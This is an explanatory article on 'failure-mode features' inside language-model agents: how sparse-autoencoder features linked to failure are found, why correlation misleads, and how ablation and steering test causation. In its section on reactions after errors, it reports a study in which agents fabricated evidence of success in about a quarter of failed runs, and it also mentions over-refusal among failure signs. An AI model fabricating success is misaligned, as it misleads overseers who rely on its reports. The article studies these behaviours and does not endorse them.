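# Failure-Mode Features in Language-Model Agents: Cause or Correlate?

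## What is a failure-mode feature, and how is one found?

A failure-mode feature is a piece of a language model's internal activity that turns on more often when an agent running on that model fails its task than when it succeeds. In the extreme case, it turns on in every failed run. Researchers look for such features by recording the model's internal activity over many runs and comparing the failed runs with the successful ones. The name describes only a statistical pattern, so a failure-mode feature may cause failures or merely accompany whatever causes them.

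A language-model agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and sees their results until the task ends. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) breaks this loop into parts. The agent converts an observation, such as the text of a web page, into tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) and combines them with its record of earlier steps. It then passes an action to an outside environment, which changes and returns a new observation. One complete attempt at a task is an episode, which is scored at the end as a success or failure.

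The score alone gives little help in finding out what went wrong. An ordinary program throws an exception where it breaks, but an agent, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, can fail silently, and the consequences of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later. Engineers therefore sort failures into "failure modes", which are usually kinds of visible behaviour. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), for example, groups them under reasoning, control flow and action, with entries such as missing context and wrongly invoked tools. A failure-mode feature is instead a measurement inside the model, and it has no description in words until someone supplies one.

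### Features inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. At every token position the model carries a vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) define it as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all previous layers. Since layers communicate only through this sum, a recording at one depth captures what the earlier layers have passed on. The individual coordinates of the vector are hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that interact with it, would not change the model's behaviour, so there is no particular reason to expect any one coordinate to be meaningful.

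A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies a more readable set of directions. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns a residual-stream vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a long list of activations $\mathbf{z}$, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i z_i \mathbf{d}_i .$$

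ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a decoder direction, and together with its activation $z_i$ it forms a feature. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation, which pushes most of the $z_i$ to zero. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of open SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, enforces sparsity more directly by keeping only the 50 or 100 largest activations at each token.

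A feature fires at a token when its activation there is above zero, or above a stated threshold. It fires in an episode when it fires at one or more tokens. The reconstruction error, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, is the part of the vector that no feature accounts for. A search over features will therefore miss any cause of failure that lies in the error, however many episodes it covers.

Most public SAEs are trained on ordinary text, so their dictionaries may lack features for what happens in an agent. Aghzal and colleagues applied one to a web agent and found that the features that best separated bad actions from valid ones mostly promoted words unrelated to the fault. The alternative is to train the SAE on the agent's own recorded episodes, both successful and failed. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) does this for a robot and reports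 that many of the resulting features keep one meaning on episodes not used to train the SAE.

### The search, step by step

The search starts with episodes scored as successes or failures, with a fair number of each. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, collected 500 episodes from OpenVLA, a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements of a robot arm. OpenVLA attempted ten household tasks from 50 starting positions each and succeeded in 51.6% of episodes; the rest reached the 520-step limit. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, used a much simpler, single-step task on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is too weak to act as an agent. Each prompt names two people and has one give an object to the other, and the model must supply the recipient's name. It got 239 prompts right and 61 wrong. Their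 study is useful because they published every stage of the search.

What a feature tells us also depends on whether the scores apply to single actions or whole episodes. Aghzal and colleagues labelled 2,071 single actions across 300 episodes as either valid or naming an option that the web page did not offer. A feature that separates these two groups correlates with bad actions, but an episode containing a bad action might still have ended well.

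Researchers then choose which layer and which tokens to record. Moghadasi and Ghaderi recorded the input to layer 8 of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. Rogers and colleagues recorded layer 0 of the robot model and averaged over the tokens that encode the camera image. Yan and colleagues, who studied agents playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, kept only the tokens the agent wrote, dropping the system prompt, game updates and tool responses. The agent was a Qwen model, but they ran its transcripts through Google's Gemma afterwards and used an SAE for Gemma. The resulting features label the text, and researchers cannot switch them off in the agent because they are features of Gemma.

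An episode may run to tens of thousands of tokens, so each feature's activations must be reduced to one number per episode before any comparison. Yan and colleagues tried four measures: whether the feature fired at all, its maximum, its mean and its sum. The choice of measure can determine which features the search finds. If a feature fires at strength 8 on only five tokens of a 10,000-token episode, its maximum is 8 but its mean is 0.004, and the "fired at all" measure counts it the same as a feature that was active throughout. The maximum and "fired at all" measures both pick up brief bursts, but a longer episode has more chances to contain one. Rogers and colleagues compromised by averaging each feature over a sliding window of 40 steps and keeping the highest average.

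The next step is to compare each feature's scores in failed and successful episodes. The usual method divides the difference between the two groups' averages by its standard error. This gives Welch's t-statistic, which allows the groups to have different variances. Rogers and colleagues instead ranked the episodes by each feature's score and counted how many of the top 30 had succeeded. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) computes association scores for a robot model and uses them to sort features into "hallucination features" and "success features". These names sound causal, although the scores measure only association.

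When thousands of features are tested, some will seem related to failure by chance alone. GPT-2 small's SAE has 24,576 features, so about 1,200 would pass a test at the usual 5% level even if none were related to failure. Moghadasi and Ghaderi applied the Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by 24,576 (about two in a million), the next smallest with 0.05 divided by 24,575, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. This left 146 features. They chose Holm over a less strict method because a person was going to interpret each feature that passed.

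The last step is to read the label. Another language model writes most labels. *Qwen-Scope* explains that researchers collect the passages on which a feature fires strongly and ask a stronger model to summarise what they share. For the top feature in GPT-2 small, number 17,491, the public catalogue Neuronpedia gave a label about cryptographic keys, which has no obvious connection to who received a gift. Labels need checking. Rogers and colleagues tested whether each description helped to pick out unseen video clips on which its feature was strongly active. On average the descriptions helped, but the one for a failure feature did worse than guessing. Even an accurate label of this kind describes only what makes a feature fire, not what the firing does to the rest of the computation.

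### What the scores measure

The scores from such a search are easy to confuse. The table below shows how, using invented counts for one feature across an agent's 100 episodes.

| | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fired | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Feature silent | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The feature fires in all 20 failures, and this 100% rate is the figure most likely to reach a headline. But it also fires in 60 of the 80 successes, or 75%. Of the 80 episodes in which it fires, only 20, or 25%, are failures. Since the agent fails 20% of the time anyway, seeing the feature fire barely raises the expected chance of failure. Seeing it not fire is more informative, because the agent succeeded in all 20 episodes where the feature didn't fire.

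Bayes' rule connects these quantities. Write $r_F$ and $r_S$ for the firing rates on failures and successes, and $b$ for the agent's overall failure rate. Then

$$P(\text{fail}\mid\text{fires}) = \frac{r_F\, b}{r_F\, b + r_S\,(1-b)} = \frac{1 \times 0.2}{1 \times 0.2 + 0.75 \times 0.8} = 0.25 .$$

If an agent that failed half its episodes had the same feature with the same two firing rates, the share would be 57%. The share therefore means little without the agent's overall failure rate.

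Two other scores use the strength of the activation as well as its presence. Cohen's d is the difference between the two group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation; by convention, 0.8 counts as large. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher value than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Researchers also use AUC to grade probes, which are simple classifiers, usually linear, trained to predict something from a model's activations. A probe can use many features at once, or it can use neurons directly instead of features. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) fits one probe for each kind of tool misuse on a small set of neurons.

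The feature Moghadasi and Ghaderi found is a good comparison for the invented one because GPT-2 small also failed about 20% of the time.

| Score | Invented feature | Feature 17,491 |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate on failures | 100% (20 of 20) | 69% (42 of 61) |
| Firing rate on successes | 75% (60 of 80) | 1% (3 of 239) |
| Share of firing episodes that fail | 25% (20 of 80) | 93% (42 of 45) |
| Cohen's d | 0.64 | 2.93 |
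| AUC | 0.625 | 0.839 |

The invented feature's d and AUC are based only on whether it fired in each episode. The real feature misses nearly a third of the failures but is still by far the better predictor. The search would have rejected the invented feature, because a one-sided exact test on its counts gives a p-value of about 0.007, thousands of times larger than the Holm threshold.

A high share of failures can also mislead in the opposite direction. Of the 30 episodes in which feature 480 of the robot model was strongest, 29 failed. But about 242 of the 500 episodes failed, so those 29 are only about an eighth of the failures, and the count alone does not explain the rest. The same two rates can be calculated for visible behaviour. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) reports that agents had no way of recovering from a tool error in 61% of failing runs and 30% of passing runs. Over-refusal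 appeared in 2% of failing runs and 0% of passing runs, so it is a strong sign of failure but almost never occurs.

### The causal question

All of these numbers come from observation, not intervention. The causal question is whether the outcome would have differed if someone had changed the feature's activation and kept everything before it fixed, including the task, the tokens so far, the state of the environment and the model's earlier layers. Everything after it must be free to change, because any effect on the outcome has to pass through the later layers, the next action and the environment's response.

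Agents usually sample their actions with some randomness, so the answer is a difference between two probabilities. For a history $h$ and a new activation value $v$, the effect is

$$P(\text{fail} \mid h, \mathrm{do}(z_i = v)) - P(\text{fail} \mid h),$$

where "do" marks a value that an experimenter has set, as opposed to one that merely occurred. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) asks this kind of question about whole steps. It models a run as a set of variables, each depending on earlier ones, resamples one step from the same agent and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. Asking it about a feature means reaching inside the step.

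An episode may have a point of no return, the step after which the agent can no longer realistically succeed. A feature that first fires after that point cannot have caused the failure. Rogers and colleagues estimated the point by restoring saved states of their simulator and letting the robot try again from each. They placed it where the estimated chance of recovery dropped to 10% or less and stayed there.

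Experimenters have a few standard ways to intervene on a feature. Suppression is any intervention that lowers the feature's activation. Ablation replaces the activation with zero or a fixed reference value while the model runs, so ablating to zero is a form of suppression. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations to strengthen or weaken what the direction represents. Experimenters summarise the result with the fix rate, which is the share of failures that the intervention turns into successes, and the break rate, which is the share of successes that it turns into failures.

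A feature can be related to failure in three distinct ways. It *predicts failure* if episodes in which it fires fail more often than episodes in which it doesn't; such a feature is a failure correlate. It is *needed for this failure* if lowering it in a particular failed episode would have led to success. It is *enough to produce failure* if raising it in an episode that would otherwise succeed would make that episode fail. Neither of the last two properties implies the other. For example, if two features carry the same harmful signal and either one can cause the failure alone, both are enough but neither is needed, because removing one leaves the other active.

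*Qwen-Scope* gives a small example of a necessity test and a sufficiency test, though neither involves an agent. In the first, a model answering an English prompt began to mix in Chinese. The researchers suppressed a strongly active Chinese-language feature and the mixing stopped, so the feature was necessary for that fault. In the second, they amplified a classical Chinese feature while the model continued a modern story, and the prose became classical, so the feature was sufficient to change the style. Papers do not always distinguish necessity from sufficiency. Moghadasi and Ghaderi use the term "sufficient cause" when discussing an experiment that sets a feature to zero, but zeroing tests whether the feature is necessary for the failures. To test sufficiency, they would have had to amplify the feature on prompts that the model got right.

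In 60 episodes in the invented table, the feature fired and the agent still succeeded, which shows without any experiment that firing at the strength it reached there was not enough to cause failure. The table can't show whether the feature was necessary for failure. It fired in all 20 failed episodes, but we would also need to know whether the agent would still have failed in those episodes with the feature turned down.

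## Why can a feature fire in every failed episode and still be irrelevant?

A feature can fire in every failed episode even if changing it would have left every outcome the same. In the diagrams below, an arrow means that changing the thing on its left would change the thing on its right, so a harmful feature looks like this:

> feature fires → failure

There are at least five ways a feature can fire in every failed episode without causing the failures, and several may apply to the same set of episodes.

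### Features that fire in nearly every episode

> any long text → feature fires

Some features fire so often that an agent can't finish a task without activating them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined features of Google's Gemma 2 2B model that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Some of these raise or lower the chance of words that begin with a particular letter, and the one for R fires on 16% of tokens. If a feature has a 10% chance of firing at each token, independently of other tokens, the chance that it never fires in a 100-token episode is about 3 in 100,000. Agent episodes usually run to thousands of tokens, so the feature will fire in every episode, whether the agent fails or succeeds.

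Such a feature may still affect the model's output. When Sun and colleagues ablated one pair of dense features, the model's next-token predictions became more concentrated. But a feature's presence in every episode can't explain why some episodes fail and others succeed, just as oxygen can't explain why one house burned down and its neighbour didn't. Only the feature's strength might differ between failed and successful episodes.

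The same problem affects labels that describe an agent's behaviour. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 20 very long tasks, such as writing a C compiler in Rust. GPT-5.5 then read 526 failed runs and marked 524 of them (99.6%) as showing a validation failure, meaning a gap in how the agent tested its own work. Desai and colleagues infer that better testing by the agents could plausibly have exposed the faults before submission. That may be true, but GPT-5.5 labelled only failed runs, so we don't know how often successful runs had the same gap. Finding the gap in a run would multiply the odds that the run failed by only 1.05 if 95% of successful runs also had it, but by about 20 if 5% did.

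GPT-5.5 also read the output of the official tests, which showed what the agent's own tests had missed. In one run, an agent's own test loop reported 34,212 passes and no failures, but the submission then failed on stricter official cases. If the code had handled those cases, the same test loop might have looked adequate. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that the mark is close to saturated, so it does little to distinguish runs. They give poor self-verification as the main reason for failure in only 21 of the 526 runs.

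The higher the failure rate, the better a signal that fires in every run appears to predict failure. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that flags runs likely to fail, and tested it on runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, 84.3% of which failed. The monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of failures caught, was 0.904, slightly lower than the 0.914 from flagging every run.

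### Hard tasks and unusual words

> hard task → feature fires
>
> hard task → failure

A feature can fire in every failed episode without causing the failures if the feature and the failures share a cause, which statisticians call a confounder. The feature really is more common in failures, so collecting more episodes will only make the association more certain.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) report in *Beyond Resolution Rates* that all 19 agents they studied failed a coding task from the matplotlib plotting library. The task was to fix a bug that doubles a figure's resolution when it is saved and reloaded on some screens, and the correct fix takes three lines. The best agent found the right file but tried to change how figures are displayed, when the fault was in how they are saved. A feature that recognises code about screen resolution would probably have fired in all of these runs, but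 suppressing it would not have shown the agents where to make the repair. The same can happen with single words, such as "keys" in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's prompts for GPT-2 small.

Differences in task difficulty can strongly link a feature to failure. The robot that Rogers and colleagues studied put a book into a desk caddy in 80% of attempts, but put two moka pots on a stove in only 12%. If a feature responded only to the scene with the two pots, about 26 of the 30 episodes where it fired most strongly would be failures, because 88% of all episodes on that task are. This can't fully explain feature 480, which had 29 failures in its top 30, because those failures came from four different tasks. But at least two of the four involve moka pots, so some of the association may still come from the task.

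The software around the model can be a confounder too. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models in three scaffolds, the programs that run a model in a loop and give it tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19% of tasks in one scaffold and 40% in another. If researchers pooled those runs, a feature that simply fired on the first scaffold's instructions would predict failure.

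### Reactions after something has gone wrong

> early mistake → failure
>
> early mistake → error messages and repetition → feature fires

A feature may also respond to a failure that is already under way. How common this could be depends on when failures begin. Zhao and colleagues studied 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs by agents working in a computer terminal. For each failed run, two people checked a model's draft labels and settled on three steps: the error that decided the outcome, the point after which they saw no successful correction, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median deciding error came at step 7. Half of the runs had passed the point of no correction by about step 12, and the first visible sign typically came around step 16. A typical failed run lasted 27 steps, so much of its text came after the outcome was probably settled.

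In one example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent tries to move into a project folder at step 2. The command fails silently, and the agent builds a website in the wrong place. The first error message appears at step 23. A feature that responds to this message would fire 21 steps after the mistake, so it can't have caused the mistake. It could still affect whether the agent repairs the damage. Zhao and colleagues define the point of no correction by what they observed, so a different response at step 23 might still have saved the run.

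Timing matters most when a feature has an alarming label. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent fabricated evidence of success, and a feature for deception might fire in exactly these runs. But in 84% of them, the fabrication began at or after the point of no correction, so it was usually a response to failure rather than its cause. In the other 16%, the fabrication began earlier and could have contributed to the failure.

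Visible error signals appeared in 72% of failed runs and 74% of successful ones, so a feature that perfectly detected error messages would barely separate the two groups if researchers counted only whether it fired. But before the point of no correction, the agent acted on at least one signal in 92% of successes and only 37% of failures. Adding up the feature's activation over the episode might separate the groups well, because agents that ignore an error are likely to run into it again.

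Repetition is a harder case because it can be both a symptom and a cause of failure. Desai and colleagues measured the longest stretch of identical consecutive tool calls in each run. In the Claude Code scaffold, the pass rate fell from 41.9% for the runs with the least repetition to 3.2% for those with the most. One run in another scaffold made 877 identical calls in a row. An agent may repeat itself because it is stuck, but each wasted call also takes time it could have used to find a solution. A feature that fires in response to the first few repeats could also help cause later ones.

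### Longer episodes

> failure → longer episode → feature fires at least once

An agent usually stops when it classifies its task as finished, and one that can't finish may continue until it runs out of time. In the robot study by Rogers and colleagues, successful episodes ended early and failed ones ran to the step limit, so activations from late in an episode came almost entirely from failures.

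Length alone can produce the pattern. If a feature fires at each token with probability $p$, independently, the chance that it fires at least once in $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1-p)^n .$$

Suppose a feature has no link to failure and fires on each token independently with probability $p = 0.001$. It fires at least once in 99.3% of 5,000-token episodes and 63.2% of 1,000-token episodes. If a researcher compares ten failures of 5,000 tokens with ten successes of 1,000 tokens, there is a 93% chance that the feature fires in all ten failures and only a 1% chance that it fires in all ten successes. Real features tend to fire in bursts, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

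A feature's highest activation has the same problem. Its average activation avoids the problem in this example because the feature fires about once per 1,000 tokens in both groups. But an average can still depend on episode length. Sun and colleagues found dense features that track how far a token is from the start of the text. If such a feature grows stronger with distance, its average will be higher in long episodes even if it has nothing to do with the task.

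The length of a run is a useful predictor of failure, but it leaves much of the difference between failures and successes unexplained. On SWE-agent's runs, Cho and colleagues could predict failure from length alone with an AUC of 0.659, while features that describe the sequence of actions reached 0.790.

Run length is also an unreliable sign of failure, because the direction of the relationship depends on what the comparison holds fixed. Mehtiyev and Assunção collected 9,374 runs in which 19 agents attempted the same 500 programming tasks. When they compared each agent's failures with its own successes, the failures were longer for all 19 agents, by 14.0% to 111.9%. When they compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failures. This held on 263 of the 416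 tasks.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Two agents make ten attempts at each of two tasks, and each agent always takes the same number of steps on a given task.

| | Careful agent | Hasty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 30 steps, 9 of 10 succeed | 20 steps, 7 of 10 succeed |
| Hard task | 70 steps, 5 of 10 succeed | 60 steps, 1 of 10 succeeds |

The careful agent's failures average 63 steps and its successes 44, because most of its failures are on the hard task. The hasty agent's failures average 50 steps and its successes 25, for the same reason. But on each task, the successes are longer (26 steps against 23 on the easy task, 68 against 64 on the hard one), because more of them come from the careful agent. Within any one cell of the table, successes and failures have the same length. Length has no effect on success here. It reflects the difficulty of the task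 when we compare one agent's episodes, and the quality of the agent when we compare episodes on one task.

Mehtiyev and Assunção note that each of their comparisons has a confounder of this kind. In their data, every agent took more steps on harder tasks. They had only one run per agent and task, so they couldn't hold both the agent and the task fixed. A feature that tracks the number of steps would look like a cause of failure in their first comparison and a cause of success in their second.

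### Lucky finds in a large dictionary

> (no arrows)

Suppose that each of the 24,576 features in GPT-2 small's dictionary fires in a random half of all episodes. The chance that a given feature fires in all of ten failures is $0.5^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, so about 24 features will do so by luck. A researcher who looked only at failures could mistake any of them for a perfect marker of failure.

Now add ten successes and require the feature to be silent in all of them. The expected number of lucky features falls to

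$$24{,}576 \times 0.5^{20} \approx 0.02 .$$

A feature is most likely to pass this test by chance if it fires in half of all episodes. A feature that fires in 90% of episodes will often fire in all ten failures, but it will almost never be silent in all ten successes. So if the episodes are independent, the expected number of features that pass by chance is at most 0.02, whatever the features' firing rates.

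A less strict rule quickly removes this protection. If the feature may fire in up to two of the ten successes, the expected number of lucky finds rises to 1.3. Trying several layers, thresholds and measures and reporting the best result raises it further.

A convincing description of a feature doesn't show that the finding is real. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found regions of its brain that seemed to predict social emotions. According to the paper, SAEs and other interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It argues that researchers should test each finding against an explicit alternative. For failure-mode features, a simple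 way to do this is to shuffle the success and failure labels among episodes of the same task and run the whole search again. If the shuffled search finds features that look just as good, the original result is little evidence that its features are related to failure.

Comparing failures with successes can therefore rule out coincidence, but not confounding. Desai and colleagues report 71 runs in which the scaffold had summarised the agent's earlier history to save space, and all 71 failed. Runs in the same scaffold without a summary passed 8.9% of the time. If summaries made no difference and the runs were independent, the chance of 71 straight failures would be about 1 in 750, so luck is a poor explanation. But scaffolds usually summarise when a run has become very long, and such a run may be on a harder task or already going badly. The summaries may have caused failures by losing vital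 information, or they may have had no effect.

### Causes that fire in only some failures

> feature A → failure
>
> feature B → failure
>
> broken environment → failure

A feature that doesn't fire in most failures may still cause some of them, because agents fail for many reasons and a feature that causes one kind of failure need not fire in the others. Zhao and colleagues sorted the deciding errors in their 1,184 failed runs by cause. The most common was acting on an unchecked assumption, at 30.7%. Missing knowledge accounted for 24.0%, ignoring a stated requirement for 14.9%, and an obstacle in the environment for 8.8%. If one feature caused every unchecked assumption, it might still fire in fewer than a third of the failures, and suppressing it could fix no more than that.

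A search for features that fire in every failure would reject a harmful feature that fires in only some of them. A search by AUC might also rank it below a symptom. Suppose the harmful feature fires in 30% of failures and no successes, while a feature for repeated error messages fires in every failure and 40% of successes. Based only on whether each feature fired, the AUC is 0.65 for the harmful feature and 0.80 for the symptom.

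A feature that causes failures may also fire in successful runs. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the agent recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs. A feature that caused some of those errors would have made success less likely without preventing it.

### What better observation can do

Researchers can rule out many of these explanations without changing anything inside the model. The most useful step is to compare repeated runs of the same agent on the same task. Because an agent's choices are partly random, one run may succeed where another fails. Differences between tasks or agents can't explain that result, because both stay the same. This comparison can't use tasks that the agent always solves or always fails. Of the 500 tasks that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, 55 were solved by no agent and 29 by every agent.

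Attempts at the same task can diverge from the first few steps. One attempt may begin with a poor plan, which may both activate the feature and lead to failure. Comparing attempts at the same task doesn't remove this confounder, because it arises within the episode.

Comparing only failures and successes of equal length can hide a real effect. If a feature makes the agent repeat itself until time runs out, it does harm partly by lengthening the episode, and matching on length would remove that part of the effect. Successes as long as the failures are also unusual, since they probably include many runs in which the agent struggled. A safer method is to cut every episode at the same early point and compare only what came before it. In the example with $p = 0.001$, the feature fires in 63.2% of episodes in each group when every episode is cut at 1,000 tokens.

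Researchers can also count only activations that come before the deciding error, which excludes features that merely respond to the error or its consequences. Someone must label when the error happened, because visible signs often appear much later. Few activations may remain to examine, since the median deciding error in Zhao and colleagues' study came at step 7. Early firing doesn't prove causation, because a feature that detects hard tasks can fire at the first token of the instructions. Rogers and colleagues could predict the robot's failures from its SAE features with an AUC of 0.68 during the first 80 steps, but some of that predictive power could come from features that detect which task the robot was attempting.

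Comparing failures with successes also cannot reveal a cause that is present in every run, because such a cause does not differ between the groups. *Semantic Feature Analysis*, which compares passing and failing runs to improve an agent's instructions, acknowledges this limit, and its method needs a separate check for such faults. The comparison would likewise miss a feature that makes a task harder in every episode, even if suppressing it would turn many failures into successes.

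Together, these controls narrow the possibilities, but observation can't identify the cause without assumptions about what else might be involved. Suppose two features always fire at the same tokens with the same strength, but only one affects the agent's next action. Their records will be identical no matter how many episodes researchers collect or how carefully they match them. Researchers have to change one feature while leaving the other as it was to tell them apart.

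## How do suppression and ablation test a feature?

The usual way to test whether a feature affects the outcome is to ablate it to zero, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi did with feature 17,491 in GPT-2 small. At each chosen token, the researcher subtracts the feature's contribution, which is its activation $z_i$ times its decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, from the residual-stream vector $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

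The remaining layers run on $\mathbf{x}'$, and the model produces its next token from the result. For longer outputs, the researcher repeats the edit at each new token. Where the feature is inactive, $z_i$ is zero and the edit changes nothing.

Subtracting from the original vector keeps the SAE's reconstruction error, $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, because

$$\mathbf{x}' = (\hat{\mathbf{x}} - z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i) + \mathbf{e} .$$

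*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses this form to preserve whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Passing on the SAE's reconstruction with one feature removed would also remove this error, so a change in outcome might come from either removal. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, report a normalised squared error of 0.21 for the SAE they used on Google's Gemma 2 9B, which means its reconstructions missed about a fifth of the signal by that measure.

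Subtracting the feature may not remove all of its information. A feature's encoder and decoder directions need not match, so running the SAE again on $\mathbf{x}'$ may still give a small activation. Later layers can also retrieve the same information from earlier token positions that the researcher didn't edit.

### Setting a feature to other values

Ablation to zero is one case of a more general edit, which gives the feature a new activation $v$:

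$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (v - z_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

In mean ablation, $v$ is the feature's average over a reference set of texts. In resampling, it is an activation recorded in another run. In clamping, it is a constant the researcher chooses. Partial suppression multiplies the current activation by $1-\alpha$, so $\alpha = 1$ is full ablation. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) use partial suppression on a reasoning model in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*.

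Steering has no target value. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, add the same multiple $c$ of the feature's direction at every token, after scaling the direction to length 1:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + c\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i .$$

The table below shows the result of each edit on an invented feature whose direction has length 1. The feature's average activation is 0.5, and its activation in the other run is 2.

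| Edit | Change where the feature is at 8 | Change where it is silent | Comparison with the unedited run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation to zero | −8 | 0 | Feature absent |
| Partial suppression, $\alpha = 0.5$ | −4 | 0 | Feature at half strength |
| Mean ablation | −7.5 | +0.5 | Feature at its usual level |
| Resampling | −6 | +2 | Feature as in the other run |
| Clamping at 12 | +4 | +12 | Feature held at a chosen level |
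| Steering, $c = -10$ | −10 | −10 | A fixed push, whatever the feature was doing |

Negative steering changes the model's activations even at tokens where the feature is inactive, pushing them towards negative feature values that the SAE's encoder can never produce, so it is not a stronger form of ablation.

Most features are inactive on most tokens, so their average over ordinary text is close to zero and mean ablation hardly differs from zeroing. The two edits differ more for dense features and when the average comes from a narrow set of texts. If a researcher averages a failure-mode feature over failed episodes only, mean ablation may leave the feature close to its usual level in failures, and the test will show little effect.

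Resampling suits pairs of inputs that match closely. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) ran GPT-2 small on pairs of prompts that differed only in the names and copied the output of one attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens) from one run into the other. Copying the output of a single head in layer 9 transferred the model's entire preference for the right name. For an agent, the obvious run to copy from is a successful run of the same task, but the two runs soon contain different text. Token 400 of one then has no counterpart in the other, so the researcher has to choose which activation to copy.

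Zero is not always a neutral value. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) notes that researchers generally regard zeroing as unprincipled except for units whose default value is zero, such as SAE features. Attention heads have no such default. One researcher used 2,000 test sequences to look for the head that drove a feature for repeated words in Gemma 2 2B. Zeroing one head's output cut the feature's activation by 57%, but replacing the output with its average over the same sequences (mean ablation) raised the activation by 7%. Under mean ablation, no head in that layer changed the activation by more than about 14%.

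Both results can be correct. Zeroing removes the head's steady output along with the part that varies between inputs, and the model was never trained with a head at zero output. Mean ablation removes only the varying part. The head's steady output may have helped keep the feature active even though its variation did not drive the feature. The researcher tested only one layer of one model and did not try resampling, but mean ablation was enough to overturn the claim that a single head drives the feature. A dense failure-mode feature raises the same problem, because it is rarely inactive.

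Averages can mislead too. Mueller relays an example in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, a point that no input produces.

### Suppressing in failures and inducing in successes

A rescue test suppresses the feature in failed episodes and counts how many now succeed, while an induction test raises it in successful episodes and counts how many now fail. The fairest level for induction is one the feature reaches in real failures, since a higher level only shows the effect of a strength the agent never produces. Both tests use a rerun without the edit as the baseline, because the agent's actions are partly random.

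Mueller recommends both directions: ablating a component where it is active and injecting it where it is inactive. Together they give four possible patterns.

| Suppression in failures | Induction in successes | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|
| Rescues | Causes failure | The feature was necessary for these failures and is enough to produce failure. This is the strongest evidence that it is a cause. |
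| Rescues | No effect | The feature contributes to failure only together with something the successful episodes lacked, such as a difficult task. |
| No effect | Causes failure | The feature can produce failure, but the failed episodes had another sufficient cause as well. |
| No effect | No effect | The feature looks like a symptom of failure or a product of the same cause. |

Each row assumes that the edits were clean and reached the right place. Neither assumption is safe.

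### Why finding no effect proves little

If either of two features can cause a failure alone, ablating only one does not prevent it. A researcher who tests one feature at a time will conclude that neither matters, although ablating both would prevent the failure.

In a larger set of failures, the two features may not always fire together. The table below gives invented counts for 100 failed episodes.

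| Features firing | Episodes | Rescued by removing A | Rescued by removing B | Rescued by removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| A only | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| B only | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 25 | 15 | 100 |

The separate tests fix 40 episodes in total, while the joint test fixes all 100. Feature A fires in 85 of the failures and could cause each of those on its own, but its fix rate when tested alone is only 25%.

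Two features can be partly redundant. Mueller describes two neurons that feed a third whose response flattens out, so that either input alone brings it close to its maximum. Features could affect failure similarly. Suppose the chance of failure is 12% with neither feature, 88% with one and 99.8% with both. Removing one feature from an episode that has both lowers the chance by about 12 percentage points, and then removing the other lowers it by another 76. With only 20 episodes, the researcher would see two or three rescues after the first removal and might attribute them to chance.

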